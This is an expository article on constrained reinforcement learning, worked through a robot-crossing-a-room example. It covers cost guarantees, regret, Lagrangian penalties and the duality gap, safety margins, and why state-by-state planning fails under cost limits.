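# Safety against performance in constrained reinforcement learning, and how adding constraints to model-based algorithms can lose their guarantees

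## Constrained decision problems and the kinds of safety guarantee

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separate measure of harm, called cost, under a limit. The agent may be a car, a robot arm, a plant controller or a program that proposes drug doses. In ordinary reinforcement learning there is only the reward, and the agent finds out what is harmful by doing it. Adding a cost limit reduces performance by ruling out some behaviour that would have earned more reward. It can also remove theoretical guarantees. Researchers have proved that some algorithms designed only to maximise reward end up close to the best possible behaviour, but these proofs may no longer hold when a cost limit is added. How much of the guarantee is lost depends on what the original proof established,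 and papers in this field use the word "safe" for quite different results.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A wheeled robot has to cross a room full of chairs. At each step the robot is in a *state* (its position) and chooses an *action* (a move in some direction). The next state depends on the current state and the action, and possibly on chance. Each move brings a reward, which is higher the sooner the robot gets across, and a cost, which is 1 if the robot bumps into a chair and 0 otherwise. Each attempt to cross is an *episode* of H steps, say ten, after which the robot starts again at the door. Learning runs over K episodes. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state at each step.

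When the next state depends only on the present state and action, mathematicians call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard treatment of the version with limits, the constrained Markov decision process or CMDP. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, and C(π) for its expected total cost:

R(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],  C(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H].

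The problem is then to

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Here E is the average over the randomness in the room and the policy, and d is the budget, the most expected cost a policy may incur in an episode. There may be several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough to show what matters here.

Suppose the robot has just two routes. The short one, between the chairs, earns 10 and always causes two bumps. The long one, along the wall, earns 6 and causes none. With a budget of 1, the robot cannot always take the short route, and always taking the long one leaves the budget unused. The best policy is to toss a fair coin at the door, which gives an expected cost of exactly 1 and an expected reward of 8. As Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020), the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, whereas an unconstrained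 problem of this type always has a deterministic optimal policy. The textbook method of working backwards from the last step and picking the best action in every state may therefore fail. Altman instead chose the frequencies with which the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in those frequencies, so a linear program can find the optimum. This requires a model of the room, which a learner does not yet have.

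### Learning with a model and without one

A *model-free* learner adjusts its policy, or its estimates of each action's value, directly from the rewards and costs it receives. A *model-based* learner first estimates how the environment responds to actions, and then plans with that estimate. In a small finite problem it can estimate by counting, for example, how many of the n times the robot turned left at the third chair it ended up by the window. The model-based learner needs fewer real trials because it can reuse each record of that turn to evaluate any route through the same spot, and the planner can simulate thousands of crossings without moving the robot. However, a plan may look excellent precisely where the estimate is wrong.

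The algorithms with proven guarantees therefore track how wrong the estimate could be. They use statistical theory to put an error bar around each estimated probability, reward and cost, and the bar shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The models that fit inside all the error bars are the *plausible models*. OptCMDP, one of the algorithms that Efroni and colleagues analysed, rebuilds this set before every episode. The spread of the set represents *model uncertainty*, which is doubt that more data would remove. Randomness in the environment remains however much data the robot collects, as with a wheel that slips one time in ten.

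An agent that plans with a set of models must choose among them. *Optimism* means planning with the most favourable values the data allow. An optimistic agent goes where it knows little, and either the favourable values were right or it collects data that correct them. *Pessimism* means planning with the least favourable values, and in this field it usually applies to cost. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) defines an optimistic and a pessimistic set of single actions. The optimistic set contains each action that satisfies the constraint under at least one plausible version of it, and the pessimistic set contains each action that satisfies it under all of them. If the true constraint is among the plausible versions, every safe action is in the optimistic set, and every action in the pessimistic set is safe. Going through a gap between two chairs that the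 robot has never tried is in the optimistic set only, so a pessimistic robot won't do it, even though good reward may well require it.

### Guarantees about cost

The weakest guarantee covers only the final policy. It does not limit safety violations during training, which hardly matter if all the training takes place in a simulator but matter a great deal in the real world. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes safe exploration, which requires every intermediate policy to be safe as well, from safe reinforcement learning in general.

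The other guarantees concern the policies π₁, π₂, …, π_K that the agent uses in its K episodes. One may add up the excesses C(πₖ) − d over all episodes and show that the sum grows more slowly than K, for instance like √K, so that the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. In this sum a cautious episode, whose excess is negative, pays for a reckless one. One may forbid such offsetting and add up only the positive parts, written [C(πₖ) − d]₊, which count an episode under budget as zero. Or one may require every single policy to meet the budget. Since the agent learns from random data, that last requirement can hold only with high probability, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, state it as

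Pr( C(πₖ) ≤ d for every k from 1 to K ) ≥ 1 − δ,

with δ a small number chosen in advance.

Suppose the robot alternates between the long route and the short route, so that its episode costs are 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, with a budget of 1. The excesses over the budget are −1, +1, −1, +1, which sum to zero over any even number of episodes, even though half the episodes violate the budget.

| Guarantee | Condition | The alternating robot |
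|---|---|---|
| Safe once learning ends | C(π) ≤ d for the policy handed over | Holds if that policy is a random draw from all those used (expected cost 1) |
| Slowly growing violation, offsetting allowed | Sum of C(πₖ) − d grows more slowly than K | Holds: the sum is 0 |
| Slowly growing violation, no offsetting | Sum of [C(πₖ) − d]₊ grows more slowly than K | Fails: the sum is K/2 |
| Safe in every episode | C(πₖ) ≤ d for all k, with probability at least 1 − δ | Fails in every second episode |

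The random draw in the first row matches many convergence proofs, which apply to a mixture of all the policies used so far rather than to the last one.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) observed this alternation in an experiment in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. They ran a standard algorithm that weights the safety constraint with a Lagrange multiplier and adjusts the multiplier after each episode. They tested it on a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, and deliberately made reward and safety conflict because the alternation depends on that conflict. Over 4,000 episodes the algorithm kept swinging between too cautious and too reckless. When safe episodes could offset unsafe ones in the measurement, it did better than the damped version they proposed. Without offsetting, its violation kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes,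 while the damped version's swings died down.

Whether a safe episode can offset an unsafe one depends on the harm. If the constraint limits electricity use or spending, using less in one episode makes up for using too much in another. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives automated anaesthesia as an example where offsetting fails, because a few severe violations may do irreversible damage and a safe operation the next day does not help the patient who was harmed.

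A bound without offsetting also limits the number of bad episodes. Müller and colleagues point out that if the sum of positive excesses is at most K^α, then at most K^α/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. Ignoring constants, with a million episodes and an excess of 0.1, α = 1/2 limits the number of such episodes to 10,000, or 1%. With α = 0.93, the rate that Müller and colleagues prove for their own algorithm, the limit is about 3.8 million, which is uninformative because it exceeds the total number of episodes (in their simulations the algorithm did far better than the bound). Some bounds do not grow with K. Liu and colleagues prove one with offsetting allowed, and Zuo and colleagues prove one without it, up to logarithmic factors. "Constant violation" may thus refer to either sum, so readers have to check the definition.

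### Guarantees about reward

None of this says anything about how well the agent performs. A robot that hugs the wall for ever satisfies every condition in the table and learns nothing. A second guarantee has to cover performance, and it usually takes the form of a bound on *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with π⋆, the best policy that meets the budget:

Regret = sum over k of R(π⋆) − R(πₖ).

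If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, the average loss per episode tends to zero. Some papers show instead that the final policy is nearly optimal, whatever happened during learning.

In the example, π⋆ is the coin-tossing policy, worth 8. The robot that hugs the wall has zero violation and a regret of 2K. The robot that always charges between the chairs exceeds the budget by 1 in every episode, and its regret is −2K because breaking the constraint lets it earn more than the best permitted policy. Efroni and colleagues therefore also define a regret that counts only the positive terms, so that gains from breaking the constraint cannot cancel losses in other episodes. Müller and colleagues defend this stricter count with the example of an employer who pays for each episode only up to what a policy that respects the constraint could have earned. The alternating robot has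 zero ordinary regret and, when offsetting is allowed, zero violation. When only positive terms count, its regret is K and its violation is K/2.

Safety and regret guarantees have separate proofs, and an algorithm can have either guarantee without the other. When a cost limit is added to an existing learning algorithm, the safety proof may hold while the regret proof fails, or the reverse.

### What an expected-cost limit leaves open

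The robot that tosses a coin at the door meets the budget in every episode, because its policy has an expected cost of 1 each time. Yet an onlooker counting bumps over a thousand crossings could hardly tell it from the alternating robot. Even the strictest guarantee in the table is therefore about averages. Its probability 1 − δ accounts for the risk that the learner misjudges a policy's expected cost because of unrepresentative data, but not for the risk that a policy with an acceptable expected cost has a high-cost episode by chance.

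A policy can satisfy a limit on expected total cost even if some episodes go far over budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten incurs four times the budget. *BCPPO* (2026) gives a more general version: if 95% of runs cost nothing and the rest cost L, the policy complies whenever 0.05L is within the budget, so L can be twenty times the budget. One remedy, used in *SteinGate* (2026), is to limit the expected value of a function of total cost that gives large totals more weight. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety requirements in three levels: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the method only encourages. It places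 limits on expected total cost in the lowest level.

At the other extreme, the limit applies at every step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a robot arm's torque, which can wreck the hardware if it exceeds the limit once, and the distance between a car and whatever is in front of it. For the robot in the room, such a limit would rule out any bumps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents seven common formulations, and the strictest is not always the right one. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues observe in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) that a drone may draw a great deal of power for a moment without harm. It must not empty its battery, however, so the limit should apply to the total energy it uses.

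When a constraint must hold at every step, an agent can satisfy it now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. A robot rolling fast towards a nearby wall has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the collision. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore requires each move to lead to a safe state from which the agent can return to familiar ground through safe states. This is hard to check when the model is uncertain. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) proves that imposing its safety requirement exactly is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), and instead enforces a stricter requirement, which keeps the agent safe but may make it explore less well than it could.

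### Why safety from the first action needs prior knowledge

Suppose the robot knows only that every step offers a left and a right move, and that one of the two causes a bump. Whatever policy it starts with, at each step one of the moves has a probability of at most one half. In one possible room, that less likely move is always the harmless one, so the policy's expected cost over ten steps is at least 5, against a budget of 1. A policy that never causes a bump also exists in that room, but the robot has no data to identify it or to rule the room out. Therefore, before the first step, no algorithm can guarantee that a policy will meet the budget.

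An agent needs some prior knowledge to guarantee safety while it learns. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the problem of exploring an unknown CMDP, not to their algorithm. Sridharan and Yoo assume an initial set of actions that is safe under every constraint they consider possible. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, sort earlier work by the knowledge it assumes. Some papers assume that the agent knows the constraint exactly. Others give it a mentor to ask, or a safe action or policy to fall back on.

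For CMDPs the usual assumption is a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is known to lie below the budget by some amount g, the *safety gap*. Liu and colleagues need such a policy for zero violation. Where the agent knows only that one exists, and what it costs, they can show that the total violation stays bounded, but not that it is zero. The gap gives the agent room to experiment. Let it follow the safe policy with probability 1 − p and something wholly untested with probability p. At worst the untested policy costs H, so the expected cost is at most (1 − p)(d − g) + pH, and this stays within d as long as

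p ≤ g / (H − d + g).

With ten steps, a budget of 1 and a gap of 0.5, the robot can take any actions in about one out of nineteen crossings and still meet the budget in every episode. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this kind of mixing to keep its policies safe, but with policies it has computed instead of untested ones.

The arithmetic works only because the limit applies to an average and an episode can do at most H units of harm. If the limit applied to every step, even one experiment in nineteen would be too many. Liaw and Plaut remove the bound on harm. In their model, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a policy it already has, for a reward that is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. If inputs can be unusual enough, an algorithm that commits in the first round without looking at the input can suffer infinite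 expected regret, even if it commits only with a fixed probability. Their own algorithm assumes that similar inputs have similar consequences, and it experiments only near inputs for which the existing policy is known to work. They prove that when every input is far from those, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and the sensible course is to abstain every time.

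## How much reward a safety limit costs

A learning agent under a safety limit loses reward because of the limit and because it does not fully know its environment. If the agent starts with a perfect model of the environment, it loses reward only because of the limit, and one can calculate that loss exactly. Any learning algorithm that stays within the limit in every episode loses at least that much.

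In a new version of the robot example, the fast route earns 10 and causes three bumps on average, while the slow route earns 4 and causes none. An episode still has ten steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step, and the budget is still 1. A robot that takes the fast route with probability p has an expected reward of 4 + 6p and an expected cost of 3p. The budget allows p to be at most 1/3, so the best policy takes the fast route one time in three and earns 6 on average, compared with 10 without the limit.

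### The trade-off curve

Write R⋆(b) for the highest expected reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most b. In the example,

R⋆(b) = 4 + 2b for budgets b from 0 to 3, and R⋆(b) = 10 for larger budgets.

The curve of best achievable reward against safety budget never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget only adds policies to choose from. It is also concave, so each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. To see why, suppose a fair coin tossed at the start of each episode decides whether to follow the best policy for a budget of b₁ or the best policy for a budget of b₂. The expected cost is then at most halfway between the two budgets, and the expected reward is exactly halfway between the two rewards. The best reward at the midpoint budget is therefore at least the average of the best rewards at b₁ and b₂.

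There is a gap in this argument. A robot that tosses a coin at the door has to remember the result, whereas a policy, as defined so far, looks only at the current state and step. The way around this is to work with the visit frequencies of Altman's linear program, in which expected reward and expected cost are both linear. They make up the policy's *occupancy measure*: q_h(s,a) is the probability that at step h the agent is in state s and takes action a. A set of numbers q is a valid occupancy measure if none is negative, the first step matches the starting position, and every later step satisfies the equation that Efroni and colleagues set out for episodes of fixed length:

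Σ_a q_h(s,a) = Σ_{s′,a′} p_{h−1}(s | s′,a′) · q_{h−1}(s′,a′).

Here p is the probability of moving from one state to the next. In words, the chance of being in a state equals the total chance of arriving there from the step before. Any valid q defines an ordinary policy, which takes action a in state s with probability q_h(s,a) / Σ_{a′} q_h(s,a′). In states the agent never reaches, the policy can take any action.

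All these conditions are linear, so the average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid. Averaging action probabilities has a different effect. Suppose the robot earns 1 for turning left at both of two successive chairs, and reaches the second only if it turns left at the first. One policy always turns left and earns 1, and another always turns right and earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that turns left half the time at each chair and earns 1/4. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy that turns left half the time at the first chair but always at the second, because only the always-left policy reaches the second chair. This policy earns 1/2, the same as the coin toss at the door, and needs no memory.

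If every policy is plotted as a point, with its expected cost on one axis and its expected reward on the other, the points fill a convex polygon. This is because both quantities are linear in q, and linear equations and inequalities define the valid q. The trade-off curve is the polygon's upper boundary, from the safest policies to the highest-reward ones. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) works out this geometry for long-run averages, and *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) does so for discounted rewards. The corners are deterministic policies. In the long-run average case, two neighbouring corners differ in the action they take in exactly one state, and the agent can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising in that state alone. Luo and Pappas apply this to a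 sensor that saves energy by transmitting only some of the time. Each corner is a rule that transmits once some threshold is passed, and the points between corners mix two such rules.

This is why the constrained optimum may need randomisation. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and the budget will usually fall between the costs of two of them. With reward and one cost to balance, a mixture of two deterministic policies is always enough, and sometimes one policy is enough. Suppose the robot has a third route that earns 8 and causes one bump. The old curve reached only 6 at a cost of 1, so the new route becomes a corner of the curve, and a robot with a budget of 1 should take it every time. The curve now climbs by 4 per unit of budget up to 1, and by 1 per unit from there to 3. A third route that earned 5 would have been useless, because mixing the fast and slow routes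 earns 6 at the same cost.

### The multiplier as a price

Instead of forbidding the robot to exceed its budget, one can charge it for every bump. The *Lagrangian* of a policy is its reward minus a charge of λ for each unit of cost over the budget, with a refund for each unit under it:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, the policy that maximises L solves an ordinary decision problem in which the reward at each step is the original reward minus λ times the cost. Any planner for unconstrained problems can find it. The resulting maximum, D(λ), is never below R⋆(d), because the penalty in L is zero or negative for the best policy within the budget. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the reward of a safe policy, and the *dual problem* is to find the λ with the lowest bound.

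In the two-route example, the Lagrangian is 10 − 2λ for the fast route and 4 + λ for the slow route. D(λ) is the larger of these two values. It is lowest at λ = 2, where they are equal, and its minimum of 6 is also the reward of the best safe policy.

The optimal multiplier, λ⋆, is also the slope of the trade-off curve. If D(λ⋆) equals R⋆(d), then no policy has a Lagrangian above R⋆(d), and rearranging gives

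R(π) ≤ R⋆(d) + λ⋆ · (C(π) − d) for every policy π.

The right-hand side is a straight line of slope λ⋆ that touches the curve at the budget d and lies on or above it everywhere else. With a multiplier of 2, raising the budget slightly therefore increases reward at a rate of 2 per bump, and lowering it slightly reduces reward at the same rate. Economists call this multiplier a shadow price. At a corner, however, the curve has no single slope, and several multipliers are optimal. With the third route and a budget of 1, for example, any multiplier from 1 to 4 is optimal.

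The same multiplier appears in the dual of the linear program for the occupancy measure, which *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives for discounted rewards. The dual has one variable for each constraint, which is that constraint's multiplier, and one for each state, which acts as the state's value when the costs, weighted by their multipliers, are subtracted from the reward.

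### Why a fixed penalty fails

An ordinary planner can handle a penalty, so the obvious shortcut is to choose one, subtract it from the reward and drop the constraint. The table shows how this affects the robot.

| Price per bump | Fast route after charges | Slow route after charges | What the planner chooses | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 4.3 | 4 | Always fast | 3 | 10 |
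| 2 | 4 | 4 | Anything: all mixtures tie | 0 to 3 | 4 to 10 |
| 2.1 | 3.7 | 4 | Always slow | 0 | 4 |

With a penalty of 1.9, the robot reaches three times its safety limit. With a penalty of 2.1, it uses none of its safety budget and earns a third less reward than it safely could. Even the correct penalty of 2 does not help, because both routes then score the same and nothing makes the robot take the fast one exactly a third of the time.

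Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a general difficulty. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise wants to be in a neutral zone between them. From the neutral zone it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or go back. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, with a third of the time spent in each place. Suppose the two requirements are replaced with bonuses for time spent in each region, where time in the neutral zone is worth 1. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the neutral zone, which leaves too little for the two regions. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent settles permanently in that region. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal, including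 the one that solves the original problem.

The optimal constrained policy always maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. Maximising the Lagrangian is an unconstrained problem, so it always has a deterministic solution as well. Whenever the constrained optimum has to randomise, at least one other policy therefore achieves the same Lagrangian value. One remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier while the agent runs, so that the agent switches between policies and meets its requirements on average over time.

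Results can be just as sensitive to the penalty coefficient with neural networks. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports an experiment with a simulated robot on a task called Ant-Circle. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot earned high reward but incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. The table would lead one to expect this sudden switch between extremes, but the two-route example cannot fully explain the result, because a robot that has to learn may also give up on rewarding behaviour before it has found out how to do it safely.

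A fixed penalty weight does work when the budget falls on a corner of the trade-off curve. With the third route available, any weight strictly between 1 and 4 makes the robot take that route every time, at a cost of exactly 1. But to find this range, a designer needs the curve's slopes on either side of the budget, which depend on the environment.

Another option is to penalize only the expected cost above the budget. In the example, a penalty of ρ per unit of excess makes p = 1/3 the unique best choice for every ρ above 2, so the designer only needs to set ρ high enough. If the penalty is instead ρ times the square of the excess, the best policy goes over budget by 1/ρ (for ρ of at least 1/2), and no finite ρ removes the violation. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties typically need an infinite coefficient to match the constrained problem, while certain penalties with a kink can match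 it at a finite one, under further conditions. It adds that large coefficients make gradient estimates noisier and can lead to overcautious behaviour when the policy is a deep network. Penalizing the excess also makes planning harder, because the excess depends on the whole policy's expected cost and can't be split into penalties for single steps. Luo and Pappas point out that nonlinear objectives of this kind break the additivity that dynamic programming, the usual step-by-step method, relies on.

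### When the price and the limit agree

In the example, the lowest upper bound, 6, equals the best safe reward. In other optimisation problems the two may differ. The difference is called the *duality gap*, and when there is one, no Lagrange multiplier leads to the constrained optimum. A gap also appears in this example if the robot is not allowed to randomise. The best deterministic policy within the budget is the slow route, worth 4. Some deterministic policy always maximises the Lagrangian, so the dual problem does not change. Its answer is still 6, which leaves a gap of 2.

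Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap vanishes if rewards and costs are bounded, a strictly safe policy exists, and the agent may choose among all randomised policies. Their setting has discounted rewards and may have continuous states and actions. The proof uses occupancy measures because expected reward is not a concave function of the action probabilities, as the example of the two chairs showed. The set of valid occupancy measures is convex, so the trade-off curve is concave. At any budget inside the curve's range, there is therefore a straight line that touches the curve and never goes below it.

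The strictly safe policy ensures that the budget is not at the curve's left-hand end, where a concave curve can be vertical and no finite Lagrange multiplier would work. In a finite problem, the curve consists of finitely many straight pieces, so it cannot become vertical as it approaches that end. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) therefore notes that for finite problems it is enough for the linear program to have a feasible solution. The result is also older than the 2019 title suggests. Altman (1998) had already shown that, under suitable conditions, there is no gap between the two linear programs for problems with countably many states.

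A strictly safe policy is useful even in finite problems, because it limits how high the price can be. Let π₀ be such a policy, with expected cost d − g, so that g is its safety gap. Its Lagrangian at the optimal price is R(π₀) + λ⋆g, which cannot exceed R⋆(d). Hence

λ⋆ ≤ (R⋆(d) − R(π₀)) / g.

For the robot, with the slow route as π₀, this gives (6 − 4)/1 = 2, the exact multiplier.

The third condition fails for neural networks because they cannot represent every randomised policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy to within ε in every state, the duality gap is at most proportional to ε, with a factor that grows with the effective length of the task and with the multiplier of a slightly tightened problem. They tested this on a small grid where the shortest path to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge and reaching the safe bridge requires a detour. The gap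 vanished when they planned exactly for each value of the multiplier. It widened when they forced the policy to treat blocks of neighbouring squares alike, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn to reach the goal. They acknowledge that commonly used networks do not generally satisfy the matching assumption, because they mostly output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance.

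A zero gap means that the best reward equals the lowest bound, but it does not guarantee that solving the dual problem yields a safe policy. Paternain and colleagues described the constrained and penalised problems as equivalent because both trace out the same trade-off curve. In the later paper with the monitoring example, the same four researchers qualified this, noting that the optimal penalty weight may not single out the optimal policy. A safety budget can pick out any point on the curve, including those between corners, but a fixed penalty weight picks out only the corners.

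### What a safety margin costs

A designer who does not fully trust the model can plan for a budget of d − m instead of d, where m is a *safety margin*. If the robot plans for a budget of 0.5 instead of 1, it takes the fast route one time in six and earns a reward of 5 instead of 6.

One can bound this loss without knowing the whole curve. Let π⋆ be the best policy for the full budget and π₀ a strictly safe policy with gap g, where g is at least m. Follow π₀ with probability m/g and π⋆ otherwise. The expected cost is then at most

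(1 − m/g) · d + (m/g) · (d − g) = d − m,

so the mixture respects the tightened budget. The best policy for that budget earns at least as much as the mixture, and therefore

R⋆(d) − R⋆(d − m) ≤ (m/g) · (R(π⋆) − R(π₀)) ≤ mH/g.

The last step assumes that the reward at each of the H steps is between 0 and 1, so the total rewards of two policies differ by at most H. Liu and colleagues use this argument in their regret proof, where the margin shrinks as more data is collected.

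For the robot, H is 10, g is 1 and m is 0.5, so the final bound allows a loss of 5, five times the true loss. The bound is loose only because its last step replaces the actual difference in reward between the two policies, 6 − 4 = 2, with the largest possible difference, 10. The middle expression gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the true loss. The final bound is also exact in a room where the fast route earns 10 with one bump and the slow route earns nothing, because a margin of 0.5 then reduces the reward by 5.

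The touching line from the previous pages gives a lower bound on the loss, λ⋆m. When the curve is straight between the safe policy and the budget, as in the two-route example, the lower and upper bounds are equal. When the curve bends, a small margin loses less reward per unit than a large one. In the room with three routes and a budget of 2, the best reward is 9. A margin of 0.5 reduces the reward by 0.5, but a margin of 1.5 reduces it by 3, because it moves the robot past the corner and onto the steep part of the curve. For a small margin in that room, the middle route is a better reference than the slow route, which is the safest policy. Mixing in the middle route (gap 1, reward 8) bounds the loss by 1 per unit of margin, which is the true rate, while mixing in the slow route (gap 2, reward 4) bounds it by 2.5.

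When the policy with the highest reward already meets the budget, the limit does not bind and there is no trade-off. For the two-route robot, this happens at any budget of 3 or more. The curve is flat there, the multiplier is zero above 3, and adding a margin does not reduce the reward as long as the tightened budget stays at 3 or above. With a budget of 4, the robot can keep a margin of one bump and still earn 10.

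The trade-off can be very steep when the gap g is small. Suppose that even the slow route causes 0.9 bumps on average, and the fast route 1.1, with rewards of 4 and 10 as before. With a budget of 1, the robot takes each route half the time and earns 7. The gap is now 0.1 and the multiplier is 30. A margin of 0.05 lowers the reward by 1.5, compared with 0.1 in the original room. A margin of 0.1 leaves only the slow route, and with any larger margin no policy meets the tightened budget. The steepness also depends on how much the safe policy earns. If the slow route earned 9.9, the multiplier would be only 0.5, although H/g is 100 in both cases. A designer who knows the gap but not what the safe policy earns has to allow for the steeper curve.

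## Attaching a constraint to a standard planner or policy optimiser

With a known model, a linear program solves the constrained problem directly. More often, a designer wants to add a cost limit to a planner or learning algorithm that already maximises reward well. Planners usually work out the best action one state at a time, and a cost limit can make that impossible. There are several ways to add a limit to a policy optimiser, which improves a policy in small steps, but most ensure only that the limit holds on average, approximately, or once training has ended.

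### Why planning state by state can fail

*Dynamic programming* starts from the last step and works backwards. Write V_h(s) for the highest expected reward an agent can still earn from state s at step h. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, says that

V_h(s) = max over actions a of [ r_h(s,a) + E V_{h+1}(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state. This works because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there, or on what it would have done somewhere else. A limit on total cost removes that independence, because everything the agent does draws on the same budget.

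The two-route robot takes the fast route, with its three bumps, one time in three. Suppose it now starts half its episodes at a second door, where the only route across the room has no bumps. The budget of 1 applies to the average over both doors, so the robot can now take the fast route from the first door two times in three. The best behaviour from the first door has changed even though the routes from it have not, so it cannot be found by a calculation that includes only what follows that door.

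When the limit applies to the actual total cost in each episode, the best action can also depend on the cost so far. Suppose the robot has to pass two gaps and must never bump more than once in an episode. Squeezing through a gap earns 1 and causes a bump half the time, while going round earns nothing and causes no bumps. If the robot's policy depends only on its position, it can squeeze through just one gap and earns 1. If the policy also depends on whether the robot has already bumped, it can squeeze through the first gap and, if there was no bump, the second, which earns 1.5 on average. A limit of 1 on *expected* bumps would let it squeeze through both gaps every time and earn 2.

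In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, Wei (2026) lists one fundamental difference between safe and ordinary reinforcement learning as safe reinforcement learning's lack of a Bellman optimality equation.

### An action that is safe once but not every time

Applying the recursion anyway, while skipping actions that look too dangerous, can fail to settle. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) give a small example in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The agent moves along a corridor of four squares: a pit, a first square, a second square and a goal. On the first square it chooses left, towards the pit, or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.7 and the opposite way otherwise. From the second square it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and slips back to the first square with probability 0.7. Each move reduces the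 reward by one, so the total is higher when the episode ends sooner, and the quickest way to end it is to fall into the pit. The limit on the probability of falling in is 0.85, which is too high for a safe agent but is enough to show the mechanism.

The probability of ending in the pit depends on what the agent does now and on what it does whenever it comes back to the first square:

| Choice now | If it goes left on every return | If it goes right on every return |
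|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Right | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Suppose the current policy is to go right. The learner evaluates the constraint for going left now and following the current policy afterwards. The result is 0.82, which is within the limit, and left gives more reward, so the learner switches to left. Under the new policy, the same calculation gives 0.89, which is over the limit, so it switches back to right. Left is then within the limit again, and the learner alternates between the two policies for ever.

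In a problem without constraints, improving one state at a time works because a change that raises reward when the agent makes it once does not lower reward when the agent makes it every time. The same is not true of staying under a threshold. Here the agent stays within the limit if it moves left once, but exceeds it if it always moves left. A randomised policy could stay within the limit, since going left about 82% of the time gives a failure probability of 0.85. Lee and colleagues want a deterministic policy because it is easier to explain, and the only one within the limit is to go right.

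Lee and colleagues fix this by making exclusions permanent. Once left has failed the test, it stays forbidden, and the learner settles on right. This is risky for an agent that is still learning, because one bad early estimate could permanently rule out a good action. They therefore apply the tests in order of time horizon. They start with the probability of failure within one step, which does not depend on the policy, then move to two steps, then three, and at each stage drop the actions whose failure probability exceeds the limit. In the corridor, going left leads to the pit within four steps with probability 0.847 and within five steps with probability 0.878, so left is dropped at the fifth stage. The set of allowed actions can only shrink, so in a finite problem it eventually stops changing, leaving an ordinary planning problem with fewer actions.

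They compared the two methods on a larger grid with a cliff, where half of all moves go in a random direction. For a wide range of limits around 0.8, the naive method estimated that its policy was within the limit when the true failure probability was above it. The repaired method showed neither the switching nor the violations, though it may forbid acceptable actions. They also warn that with certain settings the naive method's instability can look like ordinary noise, and they expect this to be worse with neural networks, where clean convergence isn't expected.

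### Adding the remaining budget to the state

If the best action depends on how much of its cost budget the agent has already used, the remaining budget can be added to the state. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) does this with a variable z that starts at the budget d and falls by the cost of each step. The agent receives its usual reward while z is zero or more, and a fixed penalty n at every step instead once z is negative. For the robot with two gaps, being at the second gap with one bump left is now a different state from being there with none left, so ordinary dynamic programming finds the policy worth 1.5.

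Sootla and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the Bellman equation holds again for every finite n, and that as n grows the solution's value approaches that of a problem in which the agent must stay within budget with probability one. This problem is stricter than the original and can lower the reward. In the example with the gaps, the robot earns 1.5, while a limit on expected bumps would have allowed it 2.

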